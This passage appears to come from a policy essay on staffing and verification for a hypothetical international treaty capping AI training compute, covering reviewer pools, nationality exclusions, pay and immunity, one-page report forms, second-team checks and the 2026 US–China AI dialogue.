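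Iran's foreign ministry described the withdrawal as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). That explanation concerned the conduct of the four governments rather than that of the inspectors. The four governments replied in the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2023) that the withdrawal would undermine the agency's ability to do its job. Two months later Grossi was still calling it a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

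A right to refuse inspectors without giving reasons can thus become a sanction against other countries. A compute treaty could allow each state a fixed number of refusals a year and require it to accept enough inspectors in every speciality. It could treat any further refusal as a denial of access. Referring disputes to a council of governments might not help, because the rivals and their allies would sit on it. An automatic consequence would be harder to block. If a state's refusals left no qualified team, the treaty body could report the training run as "not confirmed", much as Kyoto reviewers could replace an estimate when a Party withheld the data behind it.

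### A pool of 60 reviewers

Exclusions could quickly use up the available reviewers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60 people in the world are qualified to review training compute, of whom 28 understand training runs, 18 know chips and data centres, and 14 can test whether records are genuine. Each team needs two training specialists, one hardware specialist and one records specialist.

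Twenty-seven of the 60 work for a developer or did so in the past two years, and 19 of those 27 are training specialists. The table removes these 27 first, then the remaining nationals of the reviewed state, and finally those of its main rival.

| Reviewers left | Training | Hardware | Records | Total | Complete teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 28 | 18 | 14 | 60 | 14 |
| After removing developers' current and recent employees | 9 | 12 | 12 | 33 | 4 |
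| After also removing nationals of the reviewed state | 6 | 9 | 9 | 24 | 3 |
| After also removing nationals of the main rival | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 | 2 |

Seventeen people would be enough for four teams if they were interchangeable, but there are training specialists for only two. Some of them will also be busy. Experts in the Paris climate reviews declined 28 per cent of invitations, and at that rate:

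Training specialists who accept = 4 × 0.72 = about 3

That leaves one complete team and nobody to give a second opinion. Even if all four were willing, the reviewed state could prevent any review by refusing three. Three of 17 is a much smaller share than the third of the core group that Iran removed.

The same 17 people would also have to review the rival's developers, because the two nationality exclusions would be the same in reverse. If each state declared ten large runs a year and each review took three weeks, the two teams would be busy for much of the year:

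Weeks of work per team = 20 runs × 3 weeks ÷ 2 teams = 30 weeks

Few people with other jobs could spare 30 weeks, so under these assumptions the reviewers would have to be permanent staff.

Pairing would make more teams possible. The employment rule leaves three training specialists from the reviewed state and two from the rival. Two paired teams could each include one from each state, with hardware and records specialists from neutral countries. The four neutral training specialists would remain available for two more teams.

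The employment rule removed 27 reviewers and the two nationality rules together removed 16, so relaxing the employment rule could add more people. But recent employees are the hardest to accept, because they know current methods best and some will own shares in a developer or hope to return to one.

A treaty body could also recruit people who have never worked for an AI developer. Some engineers at universities and weather services already measure how efficiently programs use large computers. If six such engineers from neutral countries qualified as training specialists, the number of neutral specialists would rise from four to ten, enough for five teams instead of two.

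### Training, pay and liability

The new recruits would need practice with training logs as well as written examinations. An examiner could give each candidate ten logs from training runs that are not commercially sensitive, some with every utilisation figure lowered by a ninth, and ask which logs were false and what other records the candidate would need to be sure. A good candidate would often answer that she could not tell from the log alone. If the two rival states each set half of the examination, neither could easily claim afterwards that the reviewers were incompetent.

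Climate reviewers work unpaid. The agreement they sign promises them only a letter of recognition from the UNFCCC, on request. It requires them to keep confidential information secret after their service ends but doesn't restrict where they work next. A compute treaty would probably need a cooling-off period during which former reviewers could not work for an AI developer, and few people would accept that without compensation.

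Suppose that a permanent reviewer earned US$300,000 a year for three years and then half pay during a two-year cooling-off period:

Cost per reviewer = (3 × $300,000) + (2 × $150,000) = $1.2 million

Cost per year of service = $1.2 million ÷ 3 = $400,000

Cost of 12 reviewers = 12 × $400,000 = $4.8 million a year

This is slightly more than the US$4 million a year that Hanle and colleagues estimated for paying climate experts, although it would pay for only three teams of four. Developers may offer much higher salaries, so some of the best candidates would still not apply.

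A utilisation figure might lose much of its commercial value during a two-year cooling-off period, because developers replace their chips and methods. The period would offer less protection against governments than against companies, because a former reviewer who joins a company usually leaves public traces, while nobody outside her country may ever learn that she spoke to an official at home.

Liability raises a similar problem. Climate reviewers have no legal immunity unless the Party under review grants it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have a diplomat's immunity while in the inspected state, and they keep it afterwards for official acts. The head of the secretariat may expressly waive this immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the Convention's work.

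Compute reviewers would need comparable immunity, or a government that disliked a finding could arrest the reviewer on a charge of stealing trade secrets. Developers would want that immunity waived if a reviewer really did leak their data. But a waiver is useful only if a court can try the reviewer, and a rival state might refuse to hand over its own citizen. The threat of prosecution would therefore deter the rival's own nationals least, and they are the reviewers the reviewed state has most reason to fear.

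### Reporting to states that cannot see the evidence

A rival state will normally have to judge a review by its report. Chemical inspectors give the inspected state their preliminary findings in a standard format within 24 hours of finishing. The team leader signs the document, and the state's representative countersigns to show that he has taken note of it. The final report follows within ten days. It contains only facts relevant to compliance and an account of how well the state cooperated. The state can have its written comments attached.

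The report is confidential. If doubts remain, the head of the secretariat first asks the state to clarify them, and informs the Executive Council if that fails. Confidentiality protects the plant's owner, but when the inspectors are satisfied, a rival government that suspects the state has little to read.

A compute treaty could instead send every member state a one-page form and leave the evidence at the developer's site. For the invented run, the form might contain these findings:

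| Item | Possible entries | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Complete, partial, refused | Partial |
| Number and type of chips | Confirmed, not confirmed, contradicted | Confirmed |
| Running time | Confirmed, not confirmed, contradicted | Confirmed |
| Utilisation | Confirmed, not confirmed, contradicted | Not confirmed |
| Total below 10^26 FLOP | Confirmed, not confirmed, contradicted | Not confirmed |

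If the team lacked enough evidence to confirm the declaration, it would report "not confirmed", and a government could respond by asking for better access. If the team found evidence against the declaration, it would report "contradicted", and a government could respond by opening a dispute.

A form with five items and three possible entries for each can be filled in 3^5 = 243 ways. A completed form therefore carries about as much information as one typed character, so a reviewer could hardly use it to reveal the size of the model. A written explanation could reveal it by accident. But with only the form, the rival would learn that the utilisation figure was doubtful without learning why.

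Outsiders would learn more from dissent. The Convention lets inspectors attach differing observations to their report, whereas climate reviewers have to work towards a consensus. On a paired team, the most informative vote is one that goes against the reviewer's national interest. Outsiders would learn little if the rival's expert refused to confirm the declaration, but a good deal if the reviewed state's own expert refused. They would need to know the dissenter's nationality to tell these cases apart, and on a team of four that would probably identify her. If the form gave only the number of dissenters, it would protect her but leave out her nationality, which is the most useful information.

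A second team could check the first team's work. When chemical inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must test them, and the inspected state may keep a portion or a duplicate. A developer could similarly seal the records the first team read and keep them on its own premises. The first team would keep a digital fingerprint of the records so the second could confirm it was reading the same ones.

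Suppose that one team misses a false log 30 per cent of the time. If the two teams made mistakes independently:

Chance that both miss it = 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent

The real improvement would be smaller because both teams would see what the developer had prepared, and neither would detect a perfect forgery. A second team is more useful against carelessness or bias in the first team, or pressure on it. The treaty should therefore set a different selection method for each team. For example, the rival could choose the second team from people the reviewed state had already accepted.

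Honest developers would face more false alarms. If each team wrongly rejected a true log 10 per cent of the time:

Chance that at least one rejects it = 1 − 0.9^2 = 19 per cent

The treaty would have to specify in advance what a split result meant. The parties would also have to find enough reviewers, since in the staffing example a second opinion on one run would occupy every neutral training specialist.

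### Domestic auditors and the US–China dialogue

An auditor registered in California or appointed under an Illinois law could be completely independent of the developer and still be unacceptable to Beijing, which would have had no part in the choice. An evaluator working inside a laboratory at the developer's invitation might have all the access a treaty reviewer needed, but the arrangement would be voluntary and the developer could end it. Both the auditor and the evaluator could gain experience that a treaty body would value, but the body would have to decide whether an evaluator paid by a developer counted as that developer's former employee.

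The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI. They announced a dialogue in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The quoted passages do not mention declarations of compute, inspectors or access to records.

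On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing methods could eventually help reviewers from both countries agree on what they had seen, but exchanging methods does not require either government to let the other's experts into a laboratory.

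The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA also reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which makes foreign inspections of American developers unlikely for now.

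Export controls could be another obstacle. Three days before the meeting, the US government restricted remote use of some advanced chips and servers, as Global Times noted. Depending on how such rules define access, Chinese reviewers might need an exemption to use a jointly trusted computer built from American chips.

Even the earlier talks had trouble over who took part. At a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. A review body that depended on one government's appointees could collapse the same way, which is another argument for permanent staff.

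The two governments could use the new dialogue to work on one part of the problem without a treaty. Each could name 20 specialists and let the other strike out anyone it would not admit to a developer's site. They could then check, without opening any training logs, whether the remaining specialists had the skills to form a team.
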